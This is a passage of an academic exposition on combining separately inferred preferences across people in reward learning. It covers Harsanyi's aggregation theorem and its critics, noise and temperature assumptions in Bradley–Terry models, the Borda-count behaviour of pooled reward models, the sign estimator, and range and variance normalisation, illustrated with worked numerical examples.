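Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's theorem adds up numbers that represent choices between gambles, while utilitarians want to add up welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The two may differ even for one person. In an earlier example, Ann's value for plan B was 0.8 when inferred from her gambles and 0.6 when inferred from her noisy choices, on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The theorem doesn't show that either number measures how much her life would improve.

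Weymark adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only the order in which a person ranks gambles, so any numbers that preserve this order represent the ranking equally well. If we represented Ann's and Ben's preferences by the squares of their expected utilities, the group's formula would have to add weighted square roots of those numbers and would no longer be linear. On this view, Harsanyi found a convenient way to write down the group's preferences but did not show that the group should maximise total welfare.

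The difference matters when researchers infer rewards from noisy choices. Suppose Ann can have plan B for certain or a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, and Ben doesn't mind which she gets. Ann prefers B, since it is as good to her as an 80 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance of C. A program that maximises the expected total of the inferred rewards values B at 0.6 and the gamble at 0.7, so it picks the gamble. This violates strong Pareto, because Ann prefers B and Ben is indifferent. So we can't use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding Bradley–Terry rewards unless they match people's utilities for gambles.

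Harsanyi replied that if we choose policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities for gambles, refusing to call those utilities welfare only disguises what we are doing. Greaves defends him differently. She thinks that "well-being", as utilitarians used the word before modern decision theory, probably didn't determine how to compare the sizes of one person's gains. Several scales would have fitted the word equally well, so Harsanyi was entitled to pick one. If she is right, his critics can't accuse him of confusing utility with some other definite quantity, and the disagreement is about words.

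Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, try to answer Sen without redefining welfare. They start with a traditional utilitarian who already has comparable welfare numbers for everyone and ranks certain outcomes by their total. They assume that this person's ranking can be extended to gambles in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. Then there are two formulas for the same ranking. One is an increasing function f of total welfare. The other, by Harsanyi's theorem, is a weighted sum of utilities for gambles, each of which is some increasing function of that person's welfare. For Ann and Ben, with welfare x and y, we can choose f so that

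f(x + y) = g(x) + h(y).

If we raise Ann's welfare by some amount, the right-hand side rises by an amount that doesn't depend on Ben's welfare. The same must be true of the left-hand side, so a given increase in total welfare always adds the same amount to f. If f is continuous, it must be a straight line, and so must g and h. Each person's utility for gambles is therefore their welfare, rescaled and shifted. The proof requires that people's welfare can vary independently, for example because we can take something away from Ann without affecting Ben.

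For anyone who accepts the premises, this is a good answer to the claim that the theorem has nothing to do with welfare. It doesn't help us put Ann and Ben on one scale, because it starts with welfare numbers that are already comparable. Fleurbaey and Mongin also concede that any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's premises may give people unequal weights. Greaves accepts the same criticism about weights and sets it aside.

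They think critics would do better to attack the premises. In 1967 Peter Diamond questioned whether a group should satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Suppose a household has one concert ticket and thinks giving it to Ann would be as good as giving it to Ben. Tossing a coin seems fairer, since each then has a chance. But a group that satisfies the conditions must consider the coin toss only as good as giving the ticket to either of them.

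### Inferring the scale from a group's choices

Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, shows that if a group does care about this kind of fairness, its choices can reveal a common scale. He studies groups that evaluate each option with a whole set of possible weights and use whichever weights give the lowest total:

W = the minimum, over all weights λ in the set Λ, of λ₁U₁ + … + λₙUₙ.

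The weights in each list are at least 0 and add up to 1. If Λ contains only one list of weights, the rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum. If it contains all of them, the group looks only at the lowest utility. An intermediate Λ might allow Ann's weight to be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, with Ben getting the rest. The household then gives a weight of 3/4 to whoever is worse off and 1/4 to the other. If the ticket is worth 1 to whoever gets it and the other person gets 0, giving it outright to either person has a value of 1/4. The coin toss gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2, so its value is 1/2.

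Suppose a researcher has inferred Ann's and Ben's utilities separately, in arbitrary units, and then observes their household's choices. The household will give up a lot of Ben's utility for a little of Ann's while she is worse off, but much less once she is better off. If this change happens where her utility is 1 and his is 4, and again where hers is 2 and his is 8, then they are equally well off at both points, so one of Ann's units equals four of Ben's and their zeros match. A household that maximised a plain sum would trade at the same rate everywhere, so its choices would not reveal how the two scales compare.

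Mononen proves that the group's choices determine everyone's utilities up to one common scale and offset if and only if Λ has a non-empty interior, meaning that Λ contains a list of weights that can be adjusted slightly in any direction, keeping the total at 1, without leaving the set. Equivalently, any change that benefits one member and harms another must alter the group's welfare in some situation. A weighted sum fails this condition because some transfer between members leaves it unchanged in every situation.

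The result also requires that each person satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and that people's utilities can vary independently. The group may depart from those conditions only where an option involves trade-offs between people, and it must never rank a gamble between two options below the worse of the two. Mononen leaves open whether the method works for other ways of combining utilities.

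The researcher recovers the comparisons that the group already makes. If the household wrongly thinks that Ben is badly off, the scale she recovers will include that mistake. An engineer deciding how a program should combine Ann's and Ben's rewards has no group choices to learn from unless somebody has already made such decisions for the two of them.

### Robbins and Harsanyi on facts and value judgements

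In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins argued that no observation, including of people's choices, could show whether one person gets more satisfaction from something than another does. He didn't rule out making such comparisons, but in a 1938 passage that Karni and Weymark quote, he wrote that the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". An economist who recommends taxing the rich to help the poor may assume it, but should admit that this is a value judgement.

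Harsanyi thought these comparisons were about facts. In the 1955 article that contains his theorem, he argued that people with similar preferences and reactions probably get similar satisfaction, because we have no reason to suppose they differ. Where people do differ, he thought we could allow for it using general psychological laws about how upbringing, health and so on affect what people enjoy.

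Robbins and Harsanyi disagree about whether this inference counts as evidence. Someone on Robbins's side can point out that we can never check it, even in a single case, so we bring to the data the assumption that similar people are equally satisfied. Someone on Harsanyi's side can answer that we accept the same kind of inference whenever we conclude that another person is in pain. Even on Harsanyi's view, Ann's and Ben's recorded choices are not enough to compare their satisfaction, because his argument also needs facts about how alike they are.

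## Assuming that everyone chooses with the same noise

Harsanyi needed people to be alike in some respect in order to compare Ann with Ben. In reward learning, the usual candidate is the amount of noise in their choices. Each fitted column gives one person's gains in units of that person's own noise. If Ann and Ben have the same temperature, the two columns are therefore in the same unit. The ratio k of Ben's temperature to Ann's is then 1, and plan A has the highest total.

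A researcher can make this assumption without noticing, because leaving the temperature out of the Bradley–Terry formula sets it to 1 for everyone. When she adds rewards across people, it becomes a calibration assumption, a premise that puts separately inferred rewards on one scale. One unit of reward is then whatever multiplies anyone's odds of picking an option by about 2.7. If one change would raise Ann's chance of picking a plan from 50 to 73 per cent, and another would do the same for Ben, then under this assumption the two changes matter equally.

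The ranking of the plans doesn't depend on the shared temperature. Small differences between Ann's and Ben's temperatures don't change it either, since A stays ahead as long as Ben's is less than 2.22 times Ann's.

A researcher who knows nothing about either temperature can still make a case for adding the fitted rewards. If she thinks each person's temperature is equally likely to be 1 or 3, her expected temperature is 2 for both. She therefore expects everyone's true rewards to be twice the fitted ones, which gives expected totals of 10, 7.8, 4 and 1.6, and plan A again has the highest. Whenever her expected temperature is the same for everyone, the plan with the highest sum of fitted rewards also has the highest expected total.

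But the fitted rewards may themselves be evidence about the temperature. Ann's span 5 units and Ben's span 2. If the researcher thinks that people usually have about equally much at stake in such plans, Ben's narrower span suggests that he chooses more carelessly, and so has a higher temperature. The argument for assuming the same noise works only if she believes that people with larger fitted rewards care proportionally more, on average, which is close to what she set out to establish.

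### Counting noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit in 1881. He suggested measuring happiness in the smallest increments that a person can perceive, and giving each increment the same value no matter who enjoys it. Psychologists had already studied such increments in perception. A just-noticeable difference, as they call it, is the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect reliably, which usually means 75 per cent of the time.

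If a noticeable difference is the reward gap at which someone picks the better option 75 per cent of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are 1.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, that gap is 1.1 times the person's temperature. Ben picks C over B 75 per cent of the time, so for him C is one noticeable difference better than B. For Ann, A is 1.8 noticeable differences better than B. Counting noticeable differences divides both columns of fitted rewards by 1.1, so adding the results ranks the plans in the same order as adding the fitted rewards. Setting the threshold at 90 per cent would double the size of a noticeable difference for both people and leave the order unchanged.

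The threshold does matter when people depart from the formula in different ways. Suppose Ben is distracted one time in five and then picks at random between two plans. He will pick the better plan at most 90 per cent of the time, however much better it is. With a threshold of 95 per cent, no improvement would count as noticeable to him, and he would have no influence on the total.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive a sum of utilities from noticeable differences. They start from a model of choice that Duncan Luce proposed in 1956. Luce's famous example was a cup of coffee with a few grains of sugar. Nobody can tell n grains from n + 1, so a person is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups. If indifference carried over from one cup to the next, she would have to be indifferent between no sugar and ten spoonfuls, and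 most people are not. Luce therefore let a person strictly prefer x to y only if

u(x) − u(y) > δ,

where δ is her threshold. The threshold gives utility a unit. If x is between four and five thresholds better than y, every utility function that represents her preferences with the same δ must agree on that. Multiplying u and δ by the same positive number changes none of her choices, so we can divide by δ and give everyone a threshold of 1.

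To get from these units to a ranking for the group, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that the group also has a threshold. Under their Consistency condition, if a change affects only one person's goods, the group must prefer it exactly when that person does. Suppose Ann's utility rises by exactly her threshold while Ben's goods stay the same. Ann would prefer the change if the rise were any larger but not if it were any smaller, and by Consistency the same is true of the group. The group's welfare must therefore have risen by exactly the group's threshold. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and at any level of utility, so a rise of one threshold counts equally for Ann and Ben. The group's welfare is then the sum of uᵢ/δᵢ, each person's utility divided by their threshold.

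Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, had derived the same sum differently, from the condition that a group should prefer a change if at least half its members prefer it and nobody prefers the opposite. Suppose a change gives Ann slightly more than one noticeable difference and takes slightly less than one from Ben. Ann prefers the change and Ben doesn't notice his loss, so the group should prefer it. The same is true if Ann and Ben trade places. The group must therefore value one noticeable difference equally for both of them.

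Argenziano and Gilboa argue that this unit agrees with common moral intuitions. Most people think a disabled driver should have the parking space near the door. She is likely to notice every hundred metres and every step, which a healthy driver might not notice. Likewise, a rich person who pays 100 dollars in tax probably loses fewer noticeable differences than a poor person would. Argenziano and Gilboa's method also needs only information about choices, whereas Harsanyi had to bring in psychology.

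Choices tell us how many noticeable differences each person gains or loses, but not that the group should value Ann's and Ben's differences equally. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that one could easily devise a rule that gave one person's differences more weight. Consistency excludes such rules. Someone who thinks a dull palate should not reduce a person's claim to a good dinner has a reason to reject Consistency.

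Ng adds in a later paper that Consistency is compelling only if people care about nothing but their own goods, and if public goods and other shared conditions stay fixed. Otherwise a change in Ann's goods can affect Ben, so the group shouldn't look at Ann alone. The four household plans break this restriction, since they affect both people at once. Ng repairs Consistency by holding the other people's utility fixed instead of their goods. The sum still follows, but people's choices about their own goods are no longer enough to apply the method.

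Losses too small to notice cause a further problem. Suppose everyone else gives Ann one cent. Nobody notices the loss, and with enough donors Ann becomes rich. If the group approved every change that somebody notices as a gain and nobody notices as a loss, it would approve this collection, then the same collection for Ben and for each other person in turn. After the last collection, everyone would have what they started with, although the group had judged every step an improvement.

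Neither theory implies that the scheme is an improvement. Consistency applies only if the other people's goods don't change at all, and Ng's condition requires at least half the group to notice a gain. But with only two people, moving a cent from Ben to Ann counts as an improvement under Ng's condition if she notices it and he doesn't. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this feels like deception. Ng replies, apparently correctly, that the transfer also counts as an improvement under their own sum, because a gain of one noticeable difference outweighs a loss of less than one.

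*The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* questions whether even a single person could establish that the step from weightlessness to a barely noticeable weight feels as large as the step from that weight to a barely heavier one. If she can't, we have no reason to treat two of her noticeable differences as twice as large as one, let alone to add hers to somebody else's.

### A careful person and a hasty one

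In the parking space example, the person who notices more also has more at stake. Suppose instead that two patients, Dora and Emil, have the same pain, and that relief is worth 2 to each of them on a scale we stipulate to be common. Dora reads every question carefully and has a temperature of 0.5. Emil is tired and wants to go home, and his temperature is 2.

A clinic asks Dora and Emil many times to choose between treatment and no treatment. Dora picks treatment 98 per cent of the time and Emil 73 per cent, so a researcher who sets both temperatures to 1 infers that relief is worth 4 to Dora and 1 to Emil. If the clinic has only one dose, giving it to Dora maximizes the sum of the fitted rewards. Under this rule, Emil would get the dose only if relief were worth more than four times as much to him as to Dora.

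The example gives them equal stakes, so the sum favours Dora only because she answers more carefully. Anyone who answers in a second language, or on a phone in a noisy room, could lose influence in the same way.

Ben may be hasty too. If his answers are five times noisier than the researcher assumed, his true rewards are five times the fitted ones.

| Plan | Ann | Ben, as fitted | Total | Ben, if five times noisier | Total |
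|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

The best plan is now C, and A, which won before, comes third. Yet both columns for Ben predict the same choices.

### Why choices cannot test the assumption

Asking Ben the same question many times would not show whether he is hasty, because he may contradict himself just as often if he barely minds which plan he gets. We could test him on Xing's tilted bars, where the researchers set the true gap themselves, but he may be poor at judging angles and still know very well where he wants to live.

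Armstrong and Mindermann show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations of behaviour can't in general separate the true explanation from ones that are badly wrong about what the person wants. An explanation here consists of a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into choices. Ann's choices fit rewards of 5, 3, 0 and 0 with a planner that tends to pick the better option. They fit rewards of −5, −3, 0 and 0 equally well with a planner that tends to pick the worse one. The second explanation is absurd, but it is hardly more complicated. To tell the true explanation from the wrong ones, we need an assumption about which choices count as mistakes, and observation alone doesn't provide one.

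The same goes for temperatures. Supposing that Ann and Ben are equally noisy is no simpler than supposing that they have the same amount at stake, even though it lets one number describe the noise of both. If they have the same amount at stake, Ben's rewards span 5 units, as Ann's do, and his temperature is 2.5 times hers. Both hypotheses fit every choice that Ann and Ben could make, but A is the best plan if they are equally noisy, and B is the best plan if they have the same amount at stake.

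Econometricians face the same limit when they model people's choices among journeys or products. They call differences in noise between people scale heterogeneity. Suppose one traveller's log-odds of taking a train fall by 0.2 for each extra dollar of fare and by 3 for each extra hour of travel, while another's fall by 0.1 and 1.5. The first traveller may care twice as much about both, or may choose with half as much noise. Either way, each would pay 15 dollars to save an hour, because the ratio of the two numbers doesn't depend on the noise. A model can let the noise vary from person to person, but it then needs another restriction to separate noise from taste.

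Shen and colleagues do this by estimating a separate temperature for each person and requiring the weights on qualities such as accuracy and brevity to add up to 1. They also assume that the temperatures come from a common distribution, centred on 2, with about two thirds of people between 0.7 and 5.4. This is a weaker assumption than giving everyone the same temperature, but the distribution couldn't separate temperature from taste by itself.

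### One reward model for many people

Developers of language models usually fit one reward model to everyone's choices together instead of estimating Ann's and Ben's rewards separately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how such a model ranks the options. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the model, such as who made the choice.

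Let p(X, Y) be the share of all choices between X and Y that go to X, whoever makes them. Suppose the developer compares every pair equally often, has unlimited data, and uses a model that can give each option any score. If we set the derivative of the usual loss to zero, we find that the best scores r satisfy, for every option X,

Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(X) − r(Y)))) = Σ p(X, Y),

where both sums run over the other options Y. In other words, the model has to predict correctly how often X wins on average. The left side rises with r(X), so options with higher average win rates get higher scores. This average is the Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

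Suppose a developer collects choices from equal numbers of people like Ann and people like Ben. Ann picks A over B 88 per cent of the time and Ben 29 per cent, so the pooled share is 58.5 per cent. The other pairs are averaged the same way.

| Option | Share won against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.598 |
| B | 0.415 | – | 0.601 | 0.739 | 0.585 |
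| C | 0.444 | 0.399 | – | 0.634 | 0.492 |
| D | 0.348 | 0.261 | 0.366 | – | 0.325 |

The pooled model therefore ranks the plans A, B, C, D, which is also their order by total reward if Ann and Ben are equally noisy. If Ben is five times noisier, C has the highest total, but the choices are the same, so the pooled model still puts A first. Its ranking depends only on how often people choose each option, so it needs no common scale. But the ranking is the result of a vote, and it need not match the order by total reward.

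The vote also depends on which options the developer includes. Suppose she adds a second plan just like D. B's Borda count rises to 0.623 and A's to only 0.611, so B overtakes A, although no one has changed their mind about either plan. B gains more because both Ann and Ben pick it over the new plan more often than not, while Ben usually picks the new plan over A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the effect of pooling with a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and the other 20 per cent gain 10, the average user gains 1.2. Most choices still favour leaving the information out, so the pooled model learns to omit it.

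They prove that the pooled ranking matches the average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each option, except for some unusual distributions. Disagreement then behaves like ordinary noise. The condition fails for the Pell Grant if users disagree far more about it than about other advice.

They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. In the chatbot example, the poorer students would still prefer to see the information if they gained 1 from it instead of 10. Everyone's choices could therefore stay the same, but the average user would now lose 0.6.

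Pooling different criteria has a similar effect. In a data set from the AI company Anthropic, raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 per cent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4 per cent, and the pooled one for 25 per cent.

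They reduced the pooled figure to 13 per cent by having a model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer and ranking answers by a score near the bottom of that range. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This method penalises answers that do badly on either helpfulness or harmlessness, but still places the scores for both on one scale.

The Borda result describes an idealised developer. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voting theory often assumes every voter ranks all the candidates, whereas each rater of a language model sees only a few answers, with no guarantee about which raters see which answers. The pooled reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so its ranking also reflects how the developer sampled the pairs and how the network generalises.

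Pooled choices can hide separate groups. If A wins 58.5 per cent of its comparisons with B, everyone may slightly favour A, or one group may strongly favour it while the other opposes it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a result by Qin and others that pairwise choices can't identify such hidden types, and that rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Even a developer who identified the types perfectly would have only Ann's and Ben's separate columns again, and would still have to compare their temperatures.

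### Recovering the average under common noise

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose another way to fit a pooled model, with the aim of recovering what they call the population-average utility. They use the random-utility model behind the Bradley–Terry formula and assume that everyone's noise has the same spread, so the average is in units of this common noise. If Ben's noise were five times as large as everyone else's, his fitted utilities would have to be multiplied by five before averaging.

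They first show how an ordinary pooled model weights people. Suppose that a person's utility for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and write θ for that person's list of weights. If the differences in features between the compared answers follow a normal distribution, the pooled model's list of weights is proportional to

E[w(θ) θ], where w(θ) is the average of P(1 − P) over the pairs compared.

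P is the chance that this person picks the first answer of a pair, so P(1 − P) is the variance of the choice. It is 0.25 for someone who picks each answer half the time, about 0.05 for someone who picks one answer 95 per cent of the time, and about 0.01 for someone who picks one 99 per cent of the time. The pooled model therefore gives less weight to people whose choices are decisive.

The formula from Aouad and colleagues seems to imply that the influence of the people who care most levels off, although the paper concludes that in the limit the model ignores them. As θ grows, w shrinks roughly in proportion, so the product w(θ)θ approaches a fixed size. For someone whose log-odds between two compared answers are typically around 1 in either direction, making all their weights five times larger would multiply their influence on the pooled model by about 1.8, and no increase would double it.

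Whether this discount is a defect depends on whether the two people choose with the same noise. If they do, and one cares five times as much, an average of their utilities should count that person's tastes five times as heavily, and the pooled model's ratio of 1.8 is much too low. But if they care equally and one chooses five times as consistently, their tastes should count the same, and 1.8 is much closer to the correct ratio of 1 than 5 is.

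The same question arises in their example with two types of users. One type gains 1 from a new option, and the other loses M. If 70 per cent of users are the first type and M is 10, the average is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the option is bad for the population. Users who gain pick it 73 per cent of the time and the others almost never do, so it wins 51 per cent of all choices and the pooled model favours it. As M grows, the average loss grows without limit, but the option still wins 51 per cent. The choices at M = 10 would be the same if the second type lost only 1 and had a tenth of the first type's noise. The average would then be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the pooled model would be right to favour the option.

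The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with a count of the recorded choices in which the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. It picks the scores that maximise this count, regardless of how large the differences in score are. Aouad and colleagues prove that this recovers the ranking by average utility if users' deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that a deviation in one direction is as common as the opposite one. Suppose two answers have the same average utility. By symmetry, each user who leans towards one of them has a counterpart who leans equally far towards the other, so each answer wins half of the choices. If we raise the average utility of one answer, it wins more than half. The majority therefore prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The example with 70 and 30 per cent isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

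Equal numbers of Anns and Bens meet the symmetry condition exactly, because the average lies halfway between the two. The majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, which matches the order of the averages, 2.5, 1.95, 1 and 0.4. But if Ben is five times noisier, the same choices give averages of 2.5, 3.75, 5 and 2. The deviations are still symmetric, but the sign estimator still puts A first, although C now has the highest average. The proof breaks down because an equal gap in utility moves Ben's choices less than Ann's, so their leanings no longer cancel.

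Aouad and colleagues tested the method on 200 "digital twins", profiles that other researchers had built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play each twin and give the probability of preferring one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. They used these probabilities to fit a list of 2,880 weights for each twin, and treated the average of the 200 lists as the truth. They then simulated individual choices, pooled them, and compared the two methods at a sample size of 200,000.

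One measure is the angle between the estimated weights and the true average, where 0 degrees is perfect and 90 degrees means no relation. The ordinary pooled model was off by 63 degrees and the sign estimator by about 41. The ordinary model also disagreed with the true average about which answer was better in about 12 per cent of the pairs, and the sign estimator did so in 8 per cent. The twins didn't meet the symmetry condition, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some departure from it. When Aouad and colleagues exaggerated the differences between the twins, these disagreement rates rose to 18 and 11 per cent at the highest setting. They also sorted users into groups and fitted a model to each. Two groups did better than the ordinary model but worse than the sign estimator, and three or five groups did worse than two.

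The experiment computes its true average by setting the noise to the same value for every twin. If GPT-4o-mini states a probability of 95 per cent for one twin and 73 per cent for another on the same pair, the first twin's gap in utility is three times as large, and that twin counts three times as much on this pair. But the language model may have played one twin as a more confident person. The experiment measures how well each method recovers an average that assumes common noise, and its results would be the same whether or not real people have the same noise.

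## Rescaling each person's rewards by their own range or spread

Under the assumption of equal noise, Dora got the clinic's only dose because she answered more carefully than Emil. A researcher can prevent this by discarding the scale of each person's fitted rewards and giving each person a new unit, calculated from the pattern of that person's own rewards. She divides the rewards rᵢ of person i by the unit sᵢ and ranks the options by

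r₁(x)/s₁ + r₂(x)/s₂ + … + rₙ(x)/sₙ.

If Emil's fitted rewards were four times as large, his unit would be too, so his rescaled rewards would stay the same whatever temperature we assume for him. If the unit is the gap between a person's best and worst options, relief is worth 1 to both Dora and Emil, which gives the clinic no reason to favor either of them.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, call rules of this kind statistical normalisation methods. The rules differ in which statistic they use as the unit, such as the range or a measure of spread.

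### Range, spread and distance from the average

Range normalisation divides each person's rewards by the gap between their highest and lowest. Researchers usually subtract the lowest reward first, so that everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1. Ann's rewards for plans A to D become 1, 0.6, 0 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 0.45, 1 and 0.4. The totals are 1 for A, 1.05 for B, 1 for C and 0.4 for D, so B has the highest total.

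Variance normalisation divides each person's rewards by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from that person's mean. The standard deviation is 2.12 for Ann and 0.71 for Ben. The totals are now 2.36 for A, 2.68 for B, 2.81 for C and 1.12 for D, so C wins.

Mean-to-maximum normalisation divides a person's rewards by the gap between their best option and the average of all the options. Stuart Armstrong, in the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, finds it the most appealing normalisation because he thinks an agent with a single goal has the job of moving the outcome from what a random choice would bring to the best possible one. He doubts that the worst outcome should matter. In 1970, Amartya Sen mentioned a rule that amounts to dividing by the gap between the average and the worst option, to show that the scale from 0 to 1 was not the only even-handed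 one.

| Unit | Ann's | Ben's | Ratio k | Best plan | Best plan if D is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | 1 | 1 | 1 | A | A |
| Best minus worst | 5 | 2 | 2.5 | B | B |
| Standard deviation | 2.12 | 0.71 | 2.98 | C | B |
| Best minus average | 3 | 1.08 | 2.79 | C | B |
| Average minus worst | 2 | 0.93 | 2.16 | A | C |

Each unit sets k, the multiplier on Ben's fitted rewards, and the winner depends on where k falls relative to the thresholds of 2.22 and 2.73 found earlier.

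Range normalisation makes going from the worst plan to the best worth the same to Ann and Ben, while variance normalisation gives their utilities the same variance across plans. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Armstrong interprets the range, and the gap between the best and average plans, as willingness to pay. The range is the most utility Ann would give up to make the decision herself instead of leaving it to someone who wants the worst for her. The gap between her best and average plans is the most she would give up to replace a random choice with her own. Variance normalisation doesn't fit this interpretation, because it depends on squared differences.

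MacAskill and colleagues reject mean-to-maximum normalisation because it is lopsided. Suppose one person hates one of four plans and likes the rest equally, with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Another loves one plan and is indifferent between the rest, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The gap between best and average is 0.25 for the first person and 0.75 for the second, so equalising the gaps gives the first person three times the influence of the second. Range and variance normalisation give them equal influence.

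### Which plans count

Removing D from the list changes the winner under variance normalisation from C to B, even though Ann and Ben both like D less than B. D is near the middle of Ben's scale, so removing it raises his standard deviation from 0.71 to 0.82. Ann's hardly changes, so k falls from 2.98 to 2.51, and the totals for A, B and C become 2.43, 2.56 and 2.45.

Adding D doesn't change the result under range normalisation, because D doesn't change anyone's best or worst reward. But adding a plan F, worth −1 to Ann and 0 to Ben, would. Although no one would pick F, it increases Ann's range from 5 to 6, so the gaps between her rescaled rewards for the other plans shrink in proportion. C then wins with 1.17, against 1.12 for B. Ben could therefore get his favourite by proposing a plan that is worse for Ann than all the others.

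Karni and Weymark describe the same effect when an added option becomes one person's new favourite. Rescaling then shrinks only that person's preferences among the old options, which can reverse the group's ranking of two of them. They consider such reversals arguably unsatisfactory and note that the Borda count has the same weakness.

Range normalisation is less sensitive than the other methods to how we describe the options. Listing D twice leaves Ben's and Ann's ranges unchanged, but raises k from 2.98 to 3.22 under variance normalisation. In *intertheoretic utility comparison examples* (2017), Armstrong compares the methods on four conditions, including that copies of an option must not matter and that reversing someone's preferences must not change their unit. Only range normalisation satisfies all four.

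Armstrong worries more about details that nobody cares about. Suppose the household must plan for two equally likely cases, one with a choice that matters only to Ann and the other with a choice that matters only to Ben. The gains at stake are equal, and so are their standard deviations over complete plans. Now suppose the letter announcing Ben's case may be in blue or black ink, so a complete plan can specify a different response to each colour. Ben's utility becomes the sum of two half-sized parts, one for each colour, that partly average out. His standard deviation therefore falls, and his weight rises by a factor of 1.4.

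This problem arises when we calculate the variance over complete plans. MacAskill and colleagues instead average the variance within each decision, weighting each decision by its probability. Splitting Ben's decision into two equally likely copies does not change that average.

They call a method "broad" if it sets each person's unit once, for all the decisions that might come up, and "narrow" if it sets a new unit for each decision. A narrow method can lead to group choices that form a cycle. When there are only two options, every narrow method assigns the same gap between them to each person who has a preference, so the decision becomes a majority vote. Suppose one person ranks C above B above A, another ranks A above C above B, and a third ranks B above A above C. The group then picks B over A, C over B, and A over C.

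A broad method avoids this, and it also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. But it needs far more information, because we have to know roughly where the present options lie among all those the person might face. MacAskill and colleagues accept this requirement because they want a standard for what is right, not a procedure that is easy to follow. An engineer who needs a procedure and has a few hundred comparisons per person can at least average each person's variance over the kinds of request they have judged. This uses only differences between answers to the same request, so the free offsets between requests cancel out.

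### The case for range normalisation

In welfare economics, relative utilitarianism means rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) prove in *Relative Utilitarianism* that, when people and groups have preferences over gambles, this is the only rule that meets a set of conditions adapted from Arrow's. Their main change is to drop the part of Arrow's independence condition that requires the group to ignore how strongly people prefer one option to another. They quote a passage arguing that we can compare such strengths only by bringing in other alternatives.

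Karni and Weymark reach the same rule from Harsanyi's premises. For each option, they find the chance of Ann's best outcome, with her worst otherwise, that is as good to her as that option. The difference between two of these chances measures how strongly she prefers one option to the other. If her rewards are also her utilities for gambles, plan B is as good to her as a 60 per cent chance of A, so she loses 40 percentage points going from A to B. Ben gains 45, since B is as good to him as a 45 per cent chance of C.

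They then add one condition, called Impartiality. If two people disagree about a pair of options, everyone else is indifferent, and the two preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent too. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum. Suppose a change raises Ann's rescaled utility by 0.1 and lowers Ben's by 0.1. The group must be indifferent, so

0.1 × w(Ann) − 0.1 × w(Ben) = 0,

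and the two weights are equal. Karni and Weymark prove that a pair of gambles like this exists for any two people, provided that each person's utility can vary independently of the others'. Applying the condition to every pair of people makes all the weights equal.

The group should prefer B to A, because moving from A to B loses Ann 40 points and gains Ben 45. It should also prefer B to C, because moving from B to C would lose Ann 60 points and gain Ben 55. But the theorem concerns utilities inferred from gambles. If Ann dislikes risk and values B at 0.8, as in the earlier example, the total for B is 1.25 instead of 1.05.

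The proof relies heavily on measuring strength of preference as a difference in probability. Karni and Weymark give three reasons for this choice. The measure is natural, and it makes expected utilities easy to calculate. Also, if Ann and Ben have equally strong, opposite preferences between two gambles, they also have equally strong, opposite preferences between any two mixtures of those gambles. This would not hold if we measured strength by, say, the square root of the rescaled utility. They call all three reasons contentious and don't claim a compelling argument for making collective decisions this way.

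Karni and Weymark also concede that the measure treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't. Even if we knew that Ann's life can go much better or worse than Ben's, relative utilitarianism would ignore the difference. They reply that taking it into account might not be ethically attractive, because the group's choices would then depend on people's differing capacities for well-being.

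Karni and Weymark list six other published derivations. They regard it as an open question whether one of them, by Dhillon in 1998, is correct, because Börgers and Choo later found a counterexample to a result Dhillon used.

### The case for variance normalisation

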